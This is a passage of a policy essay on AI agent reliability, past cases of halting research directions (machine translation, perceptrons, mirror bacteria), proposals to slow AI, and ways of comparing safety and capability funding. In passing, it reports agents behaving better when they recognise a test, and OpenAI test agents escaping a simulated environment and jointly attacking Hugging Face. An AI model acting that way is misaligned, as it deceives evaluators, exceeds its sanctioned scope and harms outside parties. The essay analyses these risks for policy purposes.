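After 1,000 flawless runs, an agent's true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. A tester would need about 300,000 flawless runs to support a claim that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. Even that many would be weak evidence if the agent's real work differed from the tests, or if the agent behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested.

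It is often easier to make an agent's mistake reversible than to make the agent that reliable. In Gray Swan's storage scenario, the other team's loss would have been only an inconvenience if the system had kept deleted files for a week. Developers can similarly give a coding agent a copy of a database to work on, or hold an agent's payments for a day. These measures give people time to find the agent's mistakes before they become permanent.

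That won't work for a leaked medical record, an attack on another company's network or an operation on a patient. An agent could still prepare such an action for a person to approve, although Cummings's warning about overloaded supervisors applies. If nobody has time to examine the action properly and nobody can reverse it, the reliability researchers measured in 2026 is too low to leave the decision to an agent.

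## Whether a research direction can be stopped or redirected

Critics may be right that nobody should leave irreversible decisions to AI agents, but this matters little unless someone can stop the research that leads to such agents or move its researchers to other work. Scientists and funders have turned away from research directions before. American agencies largely stopped funding machine translation after 1966, neural networks lost support after 1969, and since 2024 many biologists have urged one another not to create mirror life, a kind of artificial bacterium.

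### Machine translation after 1966

By 1964, the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had paid for about a decade of research on translating foreign documents by computer, mostly from Russian. They wanted advice on whether to continue, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) that year. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, two of the committee's members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

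The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) explains that the agencies' main motive for supporting the research had been practical. The committee therefore looked for a clear promise of early savings or better performance, or for an operational need, although it could have supported the research as an intellectual challenge relevant to the agencies' work.

ALPAC found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month. Machine translation wasn't faster. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division waited at least 65 days for translations from outside contractors, but its own machine system took 109 days, mostly because people had to correct and produce the final text. Uncorrected output was cheaper to produce but took about twice as long to read, and ALPAC calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document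 with more than 20 readers.

Some of ALPAC's evidence was weaker than the committee made it sound. In a trial with 22 translators, eight found correcting machine output harder than translating, eight found it easier and six noticed no difference, but the committee quoted at length someone who had disliked correcting it. ALPAC also compared the output of general-purpose systems with sentences from a 1954 demonstration, which had looked better partly because the demonstration system was designed for a small set of sentences.

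On paper, ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, proposed redirecting machine translation research and giving it a larger budget. He wanted to spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language. ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at $20 million over ten years, an average of $2 million a year. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation received closer to $12 million or $13 million of that, because the total included a lot of computer equipment.

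Most people remembered only the criticism in the ALPAC report. Substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years, and researchers became almost ashamed to show an interest in it. Some projects continued, though. One at Wayne State University lasted until 1972, and one at the University of Texas lasted until 1975 and restarted in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. Other projects had ended before ALPAC reported, so the committee wasn't solely responsible for the decline.

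ALPAC was right that the translations were poor, and right to recommend better tools for human translators. But it considered only the needs of American scientists and government agencies, overlooking businesses that traded in many languages. Research continued in Europe and Japan, and Hutchins's *Machine Translation* describes a revival in the 1980s with new methods. Large language models have since made it relatively trivial to build a translation program, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The committee judged the systems of its time fairly well, but those systems gave it little basis for predicting what later methods could achieve.

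### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

In the standard account, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* ended the first wave of neural network research by proving that simple networks could not perform certain tasks. No committee had been appointed to decide whether the research should continue.

A basic perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it has to control a lamp with two switches, which should be on when exactly one switch is up. Let the weights be *a* and *b* and the threshold be *t*. The lamp must be on when either switch is up alone, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*. It must be off when both are down, so *t* cannot be negative. But then:

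*a* + *b* > 2*t* ≥ *t*

The lamp therefore also comes on, wrongly, when both switches are up, and no choice of weights can fix this. A network with an extra layer can easily get it right, because one unit can detect that at least one switch is up, another that both are, and a third can turn the lamp on only when the first unit is active and the second is not. But somebody has to find the right weights, and according to Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, research fell out of favour mainly because nobody knew how to train networks with several layers.

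It is hard to tell how much the book itself mattered. The Open University notes that people often credit it with ending the generous funding for perceptrons, but that almost every kind of AI research that relied on US government money suffered massive cuts around the same time. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the book's supposed conclusion, that researchers had to abandon neural networks, became the official one because symbolic AI was establishing itself as a field with its own authorities and system for allocating resources. Researchers revived neural networks in the late 1980s, then rewrote the official history of the dispute. In his essay *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), Papert complained that the usual version gives him a part in a fairy tale.

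The mathematics was correct, but abandoning the approach was a serious mistake. Researchers learned to train multi-layer networks, and nearly every leading AI system now uses them. A proof that one design can't do something is weak evidence against other designs in the same research direction. People judging a direction may also be competing with it for money, as symbolic researchers were. They may still be right, but their financial interest is a good reason to get advice from people who would gain nothing from the decision. The same concern applies to Marcus and Bengio, who both want more funding for their preferred alternatives, and to the companies that defend agents.

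### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" components and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and most experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years.

Biologists were enthusiastic about mirror bacteria at first. At an NSF meeting in 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose them as a compelling project to fund, according to Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The NSF then awarded $3 million to researchers who hoped to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", as quoted in Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. John Glass, a biologist who attended the meeting, recalls that no immunologists or infectious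 disease specialists were there. Chemists had briefly warned of the danger in 1992, but few people took it seriously.

The concern eventually came from someone studying security, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Open Philanthropy paid him to research biological risks, and in 2022 he took his worries about mirror life to other scientists. They asked experts in several fields to find a flaw in the argument, and nobody found a convincing one. Kate Adamala, who had shared the NSF grant, changed her mind.

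In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues argue that immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium because they often identify invaders by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror one, so it might spread through many ecosystems and kill people, animals and plants. Scientists could make it dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone else could remove that safeguard.

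"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" judged the benefits of mirror bacteria to be small because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. It therefore recommended against permitting or funding research aimed at creating the bacteria, and suggested that governments consider monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components. It recommended no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules and supported continuing most research on ordinary synthetic cells. This is close to the full argument for abandoning a research direction: the risk is large, the benefit is small, the effort has better uses, and there is a realistic way to stop.

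The scientists had no power to forbid the research, but the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation heeded their warning and announced that it would not fund work leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Two of the scientists behind the *Science* paper wrote for Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. In July 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) also reported that no known group was actively working toward that goal.

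That month the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions that receive such funding may also have to report prohibited work that others fund. The rules largely don't apply to private companies that receive no federal money, and the policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would take further legislation.

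The same policy is controversial partly because it covers much more than mirror life, also ending funding for research that makes viruses and other biological agents more dangerous. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safe facilities instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease. His objection isn't specifically about mirror organisms, but it shows how a fairly uncontroversial ban can become part of a disputed policy.

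Biologists also disagree about where to stop. Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, the structures that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror ribosomes could be worth developing because they might produce medicines more efficiently. He considers a mirror organism far beyond present science.

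Others doubt the danger. Andrew Ellington, a biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage". Some speakers at a 2026 National Academies workshop thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. Nobody can safely test the danger by building the bacterium and releasing it. Studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules would help, but if nobody builds the bacterium, researchers may never find out whether the restraint was necessary.

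### How agents differ from the three cases

Machine translation and neural networks had few paying customers when they lost support. Mirror bacteria have none, although Glass says in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he can imagine a drug company promising to build them safely. Customers already spend heavily on AI agents, so withdrawing government research grants would barely affect the companies building them.

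| Research direction | Commercial value at the time | Who could continue the work | How easy the work was to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | Small | A few research groups, including some abroad | Easy for the agencies that funded most American work |
| Neural networks, 1969 | Small | Small research groups, even with little money | Easy when researchers published or applied for grants, harder otherwise |
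| Mirror life, 2024 | None yet, with other ways to make most of the useful products | A few well-equipped laboratories, but more if costs fall | Hard, though suppliers could report suspicious orders |
| AI agents, 2026 | Very large | A few companies for the most capable models, many people for agents built on existing ones | Large data centres are hard to hide, but agent software is easy to hide |

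Efforts to create mirror life are also hard to detect. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) finds few reliable early warning signs. It recommends working openly with other scientific powers, especially China, because secret programmes would create mistrust and might start a race. For AI agents, the number of actors a government would have to monitor depends on what it wants to stop. It could plausibly monitor the few companies that train the most capable models, but not every programmer who connects an existing model to a web browser.

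The biologists also acted early, before anyone had made a mirror bacterium or built a business on it. Adam Day of the United Nations University observed that regulators often give technologies serious attention only after markets depend on them, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Markets already depend on AI agents, so the mirror-life case is more useful as a model for systems that nobody has built yet, such as the long-term planning agents that worry Cohen and colleagues.

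### When a temporary policy can have a permanent effect

If money drives research on agents, changing which research is profitable may work better than asking researchers to stop. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous, 2012) studies this possibility in a model with a dirty technology, such as coal power, and a clean alternative. Scientists in the model work on whichever offers more profit.

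That profit depends on the chance of a discovery, but it is also higher when the product sells at a higher price, when more of the economy uses it, and when earlier research has already made the technology good, because each discovery improves on what exists. A technology that is ahead therefore tends to attract more research and get further ahead, provided customers can easily switch to it from the alternative.

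Economists measure how easily customers switch with the *elasticity of substitution*, ε. If ε is 3 and one product becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other, customers use about 3 percent more of it relative to the other. In the model, if both kinds of research are equally likely to succeed and one ignores the effect of the newest discoveries, then:

profit from research on the leading technology ÷ profit from research on the other = (lead)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

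The lead is how many times as productive the leading technology is, and α is the share of machines in production costs, which the economists set at one third. Suppose the dirty technology is eight times as productive as the clean one:

| Elasticity of substitution | Profit from dirty research relative to clean research | Effect of a large but temporary subsidy for clean research |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (close substitutes) | 16 times | Research stays clean, and dirty production eventually shrinks |
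| 1.25 (weak substitutes) | 1.4 times | Research stays clean, but dirty production keeps growing |
| 0.5 (complements) | 0.5 times | No permanent switch, because each technology needs the other |

When the clean and dirty technologies are close substitutes, the initial subsidy must be large enough to overcome a sixteenfold difference in profit, but it can be temporary. If the clean technology doubled in productivity every year while research on the dirty one stopped, it would catch up in three years. After that, scientists would choose clean research without a subsidy. Waiting makes the policy more expensive because the dirty technology's lead grows.

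Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a tax to make polluters pay for the damage they do now and a subsidy to change what scientists work on. A government could try to do both with the tax alone, but the tax would have to be higher and would reduce production more than necessary. The car industry provides some evidence for this theory. Aghion and colleagues found in 2016 that carmakers facing higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean technology, and that firms with a history of clean innovation tended to continue it.

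### Whether non-agentic AI is a close substitute

Non-agentic AI could be quite a close substitute for agentic AI in answering questions. A chemist who wants to know which of fifty compounds is most likely to work may not care whether the answer comes from an agent or from a non-agentic predictor such as Scientist AI. If the predictor were better and cheaper, she would switch. Non-agentic AI is a poor substitute when the task is an action, such as booking a hotel room.

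Scientist AI would be closer to a complement to agents if it were used as a guardrail, because it would make them safer and easier to sell. Under the model, research on guardrails should become more profitable as agents improve, because unsafe actions would be the main thing holding agents back. That would be good for safety, but it wouldn't move research away from agents.

Another problem with applying the model to AI is that it treats progress in clean and dirty technology as separate, so a better solar panel doesn't improve a coal plant. But an AI predictor that is more accurate about medicine or software can also make a better agent once a programmer runs it in a loop. A subsidy for non-agentic AI could therefore improve agents too. LawZero's public funding is also tiny compared with commercial investment in agents.

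Limited agents can replace fully autonomous ones in many jobs. A government could make developers pay for damage caused by agents that exceed their limits, and subsidise research on secure test environments and ways to make agents' actions reversible. As those tools improved, limited agents might become the cheaper choice even without the subsidy.

The effect of a temporary policy might not be permanent, however. A developer may be able to remove an agent's limits in an afternoon, whereas a carmaker that has spent ten years on electric engines can't quickly return to petrol. The effect would last only if customers came to value the limits, for instance because insurers demanded them or because they prevented expensive mistakes. If customers preferred agents without limits, the rules would have to stay in place.

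### Present attempts to stop or slow AI

The most drastic current proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A criminal ban could cover privately funded research, which the policy on mirror life largely can't. It could also change investors' expectations, since they would have little reason to finance a product that nobody may sell.

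*Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the ban is so broad it would reach existing systems. The *Science* paper identifies a specific thing that no one should make, and chemists can tell whether a set of genes is a mirror genome. Regulators would find it much harder to decide whether a model is a precursor to superintelligence.

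In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Its target is clearer, but AI already writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, and some of that code presumably helps build new models. A workable law would need to specify either how much a person must contribute or which uses of AI in research are allowed.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures in general. They argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather reduce uncertainty about the risks and make society resilient to many kinds of failure. That approach is sensible for failures people can recover from, but less convincing for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to learn from it. A supporter of the ban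 would say that it is meant to prevent such a catastrophe.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

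A lawsuit doesn't need a majority in Congress, and it could force companies to defend their safety practices in public. But the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that developing a model is an unfair business practice, which is harder than showing that the technology is risky. A judge would also have to decide which models are too advanced and keep checking that the companies comply. Even a complete victory would bind only the defendants, and customers could turn to other developers. Executives may also stop warning about risks if plaintiffs can use those warnings against them.

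In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees made a milder request in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urging the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They have technical knowledge that legislators lack, and companies depend on their work. No company or country will slow down for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same, and their proposal also addresses that problem.

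The letter's weakness is that governments could spend years developing the tools to slow down while agents became more capable, and then disagree about when to use them. Still, the tools might make possible an agreement that would otherwise collapse through mistrust. Kalra and colleagues recommend a similar order for mirror life, with shared risk assessments and early norms before anyone is close to creating it.

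Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but wants laws for the most advanced laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He also suggests that laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

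The more often that wait applies, the more it would slow development. If a laboratory produced a much stronger model every twelve months and lost 90 days each time, the cycle would take about fifteen months, and progress would be a fifth slower. With a new model every four months, the cycle would lengthen to seven months, and progress would be 43 percent slower. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. People who want to end the research will find the delay far too short, but it would give evaluators a chance to find a dangerous model before it influenced its successor.

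Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company would use regulation to protect itself from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than a small rival. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, an odd request if the company's only aim is profit. Legislators could reduce the risk of capture by applying the rules only to highly capable AI systems and by having people with no ties to the companies write the tests.

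These four attempts concentrate on holding AI back. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, holding a technology back is an expensive way to redirect research unless the government also funds an alternative. By contrast, Pierce proposed a budget for what should replace machine translation, and the biologists could point to chemical methods that already worked.

### Banning a use and leaving research alone

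The EU's ban on "nudification" apps is much narrower, and it has become law. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, added it to the AI Act. The ban also covers AI-generated sexual images of children. The harm is easy to describe and has identifiable victims, and few respectable businesses depend on these uses of AI. Legislators could therefore ban them without deciding what to do about image generation as a whole.

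The ban doesn't remove image models that people have already downloaded, so some abuse will continue. It also doesn't mean that the EU is becoming stricter about AI in general, since the same amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Legislators could ban particular uses of agents in the same way, such as operating a weapon or approving an irreversible medical procedure without a person involved. Such bans would make agents for those jobs less profitable to build, and developers might work more on other applications. But an agent's most worrying abilities, such as writing code and finding security flaws, are also the ones customers value, so a government could not remove a single harmful product and leave the rest alone.

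Bans on uses of AI would also not cover harm during research. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research and development, but not testing in real-world conditions. The July hacking test would probably have been exempt because OpenAI meant it to run in a simulated environment, even though the agents reached the real world and broke into Hugging Face. The EU could close this gap without forbidding the research by requiring developers to isolate tests of agents that can attack outside networks.

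## How funding for risky and promising research could be compared

A government or foundation with $100 million for AI research could give it to a team that builds AI agents or to one that builds non-agentic AI, such as Scientist AI. Laws against particular uses of AI don't help much with that choice. An economist would start by estimating what the money would change. Other methods need fewer numbers, mostly because they consider fewer factors.

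### Expected value at the margin

The expected value of an outcome is its value multiplied by its probability. A funder should count only the difference that its own grant makes, which economists call the value at the margin. This can be very different from the average value of everything people have already spent on a research direction. For a direction that might do both good and harm:

value of a grant = (increase in the chance of the benefit × size of the benefit) − (increase in the chance of a catastrophe × cost of the catastrophe)

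Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending $100 million on research into AI agents would raise the chance of a $10 billion benefit by half a percentage point, which is worth $50 million on average. It would also raise the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, an expected loss of $100 million. Spending the same sum on non-agentic AI would raise the chance of a $5 billion benefit by 2 points, worth $100 million, and lower the chance of the catastrophe by 0.005 points, worth another $50 million.

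Non-agentic AI wins easily on these numbers. But another funder might believe that agents add only a tenth as much risk, that the grant would do a quarter as much for non-agentic AI's chance of success, and that non-agentic AI would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The ranking then reverses:

| Grant of $100 million | Expected benefit | Effect of changed risk | Total | Total minus the grant |
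|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, original numbers | $50m | −$100m | −$50m | −$150m |
| Non-agentic AI, original numbers | $100m | +$50m | $150m | $50m |
| Agents, a tenth of the added risk | $50m | −$10m | $40m | −$60m |
| Non-agentic AI, a quarter of the success and no effect on risk | $25m | $0 | $25m | −$75m |

The agents grant is worth more than the other in the revised version, but neither is worth its $100 million. A funder who believed those numbers should keep the money or look for a better project.

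The ranking reverses only if the funder makes all three changes; otherwise, non-agentic AI still comes first. But the ranking is less robust than this suggests, because the three beliefs tend to go together. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely will lower both risk figures. If both are ten times smaller, agents are worth $40 million. The ranking then reverses if the funder also doubts that non-agentic AI will work. With a quarter of its original chance of success, non-agentic AI is worth $30 million.

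Expected value also leaves out some things that people care about. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $100 million, but a government can absorb the certain loss without much trouble. Expected value also ignores who gains and who loses. Customers would get much of the benefit from agents, while a catastrophe would mostly harm third parties.

### Which inputs people can measure

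The size of the grant is the only input in the example that a funder knows exactly. Researchers can measure how well agents perform particular tasks, and company revenue roughly indicates what customers expect to gain. Neither shows how much another $100 million would change the chance of success. A funder could learn something about this effect by choosing at random among applications that looked equally good, then comparing the funded and unfunded teams several years later. This would work better for a hundred small grants than for one large one.

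Nobody can measure the change in catastrophe risk in this way, because there is only one history to observe. With the original numbers, the grant for agents has a total value of zero if it adds 1 in 20,000 to the chance of catastrophe. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb for testing agents, a researcher would need 60,000 independent histories without a catastrophe to show that the added risk was no higher than that.

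Forecasts of AI catastrophe are a poor basis for comparing research funding. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of catastrophe during a fast and unregulated period of AI development at 75 percent. Gan also cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These forecasts cover somewhat different events and periods, but the range is still very wide, and none estimates the effect of a single grant.

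The calculation is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter. Two funders who value the benefit of agents at $10 billion and $12 billion would still agree on the original ranking. If their estimates of catastrophic risk differ tenfold, they should spend their time on that disagreement.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many foundations avoid estimating the effect of a grant directly. They ask how important a problem is, how tractable it is (how much progress extra work would bring) and how neglected it is. 80,000 Hours, the careers advice organisation, defines the three so that multiplying them gives the value of an extra dollar:

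good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more spending) × (% more spending per extra dollar)

Only the last factor, neglectedness, is fairly easy to measure. An extra $100 million is a 20 percent increase for a field that spends $500 million a year and a 0.2 percent increase for one that spends $50 billion. If the two fields' problems were equally important and equally tractable, the money would do a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

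The method assumes that progress rises smoothly with spending. A project that needs $1 billion of computing power before it produces anything would gain little from $100 million, however neglected it was. A field may also be small because informed people have concluded that it won't work.

A more serious omission is that the formula doesn't subtract the harm a research direction might do if it succeeded. Research on mirror bacteria was badly neglected in 2019, and the biologists who recommended funding it considered it important and feasible. A funder comparing risky directions therefore has to estimate the harm separately, which again requires a number that nobody can measure.

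### What experts thought in 2025

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, tried to rank research that makes AI more reliable and secure. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 took part, each using a scale from 1 to 5 and rating only areas they knew.

The experts rated each area's importance by how strongly they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. They rated its tractability by whether about $10 million in funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

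| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Experts who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 to 4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception and related abilities | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
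| Security when several agents interact | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6 to 7 |
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |

The exact order of the areas means very little. Three experts rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its score would have dropped to 19.83, putting it third. The rating for monitoring agents is more reliable because it comes from nine people. Multiplying the ratings also assumes that a step from 2 to 3 means as much as a step from 4 to 5, but the experts weren't asked whether it does.

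The survey probably overrates every area somewhat. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers on the listed areas, then asked them to rate the areas they were expert in. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, which is unsurprising because most researchers think their own work is worth funding.

Later events have supported some of the judgements. The experts rated every area involving interactions between agents among the top 30, more than a year before OpenAI's agents found each other and attacked Hugging Face together. They also thought access control was very important but that $10 million would not achieve much. That is useful advice for a government, which can afford larger projects than most foundations.

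The survey can't settle the choice between agents and non-agentic AI, because no respondent rated building agents. It also didn't ask how neglected each area was or subtract any harm the research might cause. One respondent warned, unprompted, that forecasting new abilities might also help developers create them.

Actual grant-making relies on even fewer judges. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes a funding round in which twelve part-time recommenders advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives mostly to work on extreme risks from AI. One of the round's three themed tracks received $31.2 million, though the fund had expected it to receive $2 million to $4 million. The fund also asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants that might do more harm than good. Their advice was not binding, but few funders consult anyone in this way,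 though it costs little and can reveal objections that enthusiasts have missed.

### Spending on safety and on capabilities

Estimates of philanthropic spending on AI safety are rough but improving. The grants Manifund lists for 2025 total about $570 million, and the funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

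Companies also do safety research, but they publish less about it. Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that laboratories report how they divide their computing power. Its own safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power it devoted to research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If a company spent $10 billion a year on computing power for research, 6 percent would be $600 million, more than all the grants on Manifund's list for 2025 combined.

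Nobody has a reliable total for spending on research that makes AI more capable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, about 500 times the philanthropic grants for safety. But that investment also pays for serving customers, ordinary software and some safety research. If only a tenth went to capability research, that would still be about 50 times the grants.

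Governments are smaller funders, at least outside defence. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in American government contracts and grants for AI over the twelve years to 2024. The totals have since risen sharply. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) finds that the Defense Department's AI contracts have a potential value of $90.7 billion, or 98.9 percent of the federal total. Potential value is not the same as money spent, but the Defense Department almost certainly decides what most of the federal money is for.

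| Spending | Amount | Main problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants for AI safety, 2025 | About $570 million | Omits companies' own safety research |
| The same, expected for 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Partly a forecast, with some double counting |
| Anthropic's safety research, one week in July 2026 | About 6% of its research computing | One company, and no amount in dollars |
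| Private investment in American AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | Includes much more than capability research |
| US Defense Department AI contracts, 2026 | $90.7 billion | Potential value, for all kinds of AI work |

These totals affect how neglected safety looks. An extra $100 million would have increased the 2025 grants by 18 percent but would increase the 2026 grants by only 5 percent. If nothing else had changed, a safety grant would do less than a third as much good as it would have a year earlier. But agents have become more capable, and the problem may be more urgent. Even so, a funder who learned in 2022 that AI safety was extremely neglected should check the figures again.

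Better records of how companies use their computing power would help with this comparison. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every task it runs on its chips, classify the tasks and publish the totals. In their examples, capability research takes 66 percent of a company's computing power without an agreement to slow down and 20 percent with one. They warn that companies under such an agreement would be tempted to disguise capability research, and that simple logs would not catch them. They think stricter audits could reduce the error to as little as about 6 percent.

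### When one funder's money replaces another's

A grant does less than it appears to if somebody else would have paid for the same work. Suppose a government gives $100 million to non-agentic AI and companies respond by cutting their own spending on it by $40 million. Only $60 million of the research is new. With the original numbers, and assuming the benefits are proportional to the amount of new research, the grant is worth $90 million instead of $150 million.

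The companies also have $40 million to spend on something else. If they spend it on agents, that spending does $20 million of net harm by the same numbers, and the grant's total value falls to $70 million. In this way, a subsidy for safer research could pay for some of the riskier research it was meant to replace.

By the same reasoning, public grants for agents seem mostly pointless. Companies already spend so much on agents that a government grant might replace $90 million of private money for every $100 million it provided. The extra benefit and risk would then be a tenth of what they would be if the grant replaced no private money. By contrast, no company was going to build LawZero's Scientist AI, so most of its public money probably pays for work that would not otherwise have happened.

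Funders can design grants to make it less likely that their giving discourages others. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor, promised $10 million to a new fund called Lightcone Commons on condition that others gave $10 million too. That condition gives other funders a reason to contribute, whereas an unconditional gift might have discouraged them.

Funds that mix money from several sources are harder to judge. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million from governments, charities and companies and has announced its first 60 grants. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million and said it would pay for additional projects that had already passed the fund's review, so the gift expanded the fund. Whether it expanded safety research as a whole depends on what OpenAI would otherwise have done with the money, which only OpenAI could know.

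### Research that serves safety and capability together

Much safety research also makes AI more useful. For example, an agent that detects its own mistakes does less damage and sells better. If the improvement leads to the earlier release of more dangerous agents, a funder should subtract the resulting harm from the project's benefit. Suppose a project lowers the chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion by 0.005 percentage points, which is worth $50 million, but also speeds up the release of agents, which raises the chance by 0.003 percentage points. The project's net effect on risk is then worth $20 million.

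Companies have good reason to pay for research that improves their products, so a public funder can often leave it to them. Research on detecting deception or testing for dangerous abilities has less commercial value, so grants for it are less likely to replace company money. But commercial value can also be a reason to fund a safety method, because companies adopt a method quickly when it also makes their agents better, while one that only adds cost may go unused until a law requires it.

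The overlap also makes promises about safety spending harder to design. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. If a regulator requires more safety research, the laboratory has to take computing power from one of the other two uses. Development continues at the same pace if the laboratory takes it from customers. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but customers wait longer for better models.

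Taking it from customers early on works nearly as well as the best rule Gan tested. It reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in the main scenario, and from 25 to 14 percent in a more optimistic one. The regulator also loses little by fixing the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless safety research also advances capability. In that case, requiring more safety research can speed up the development that worries the regulator.

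### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

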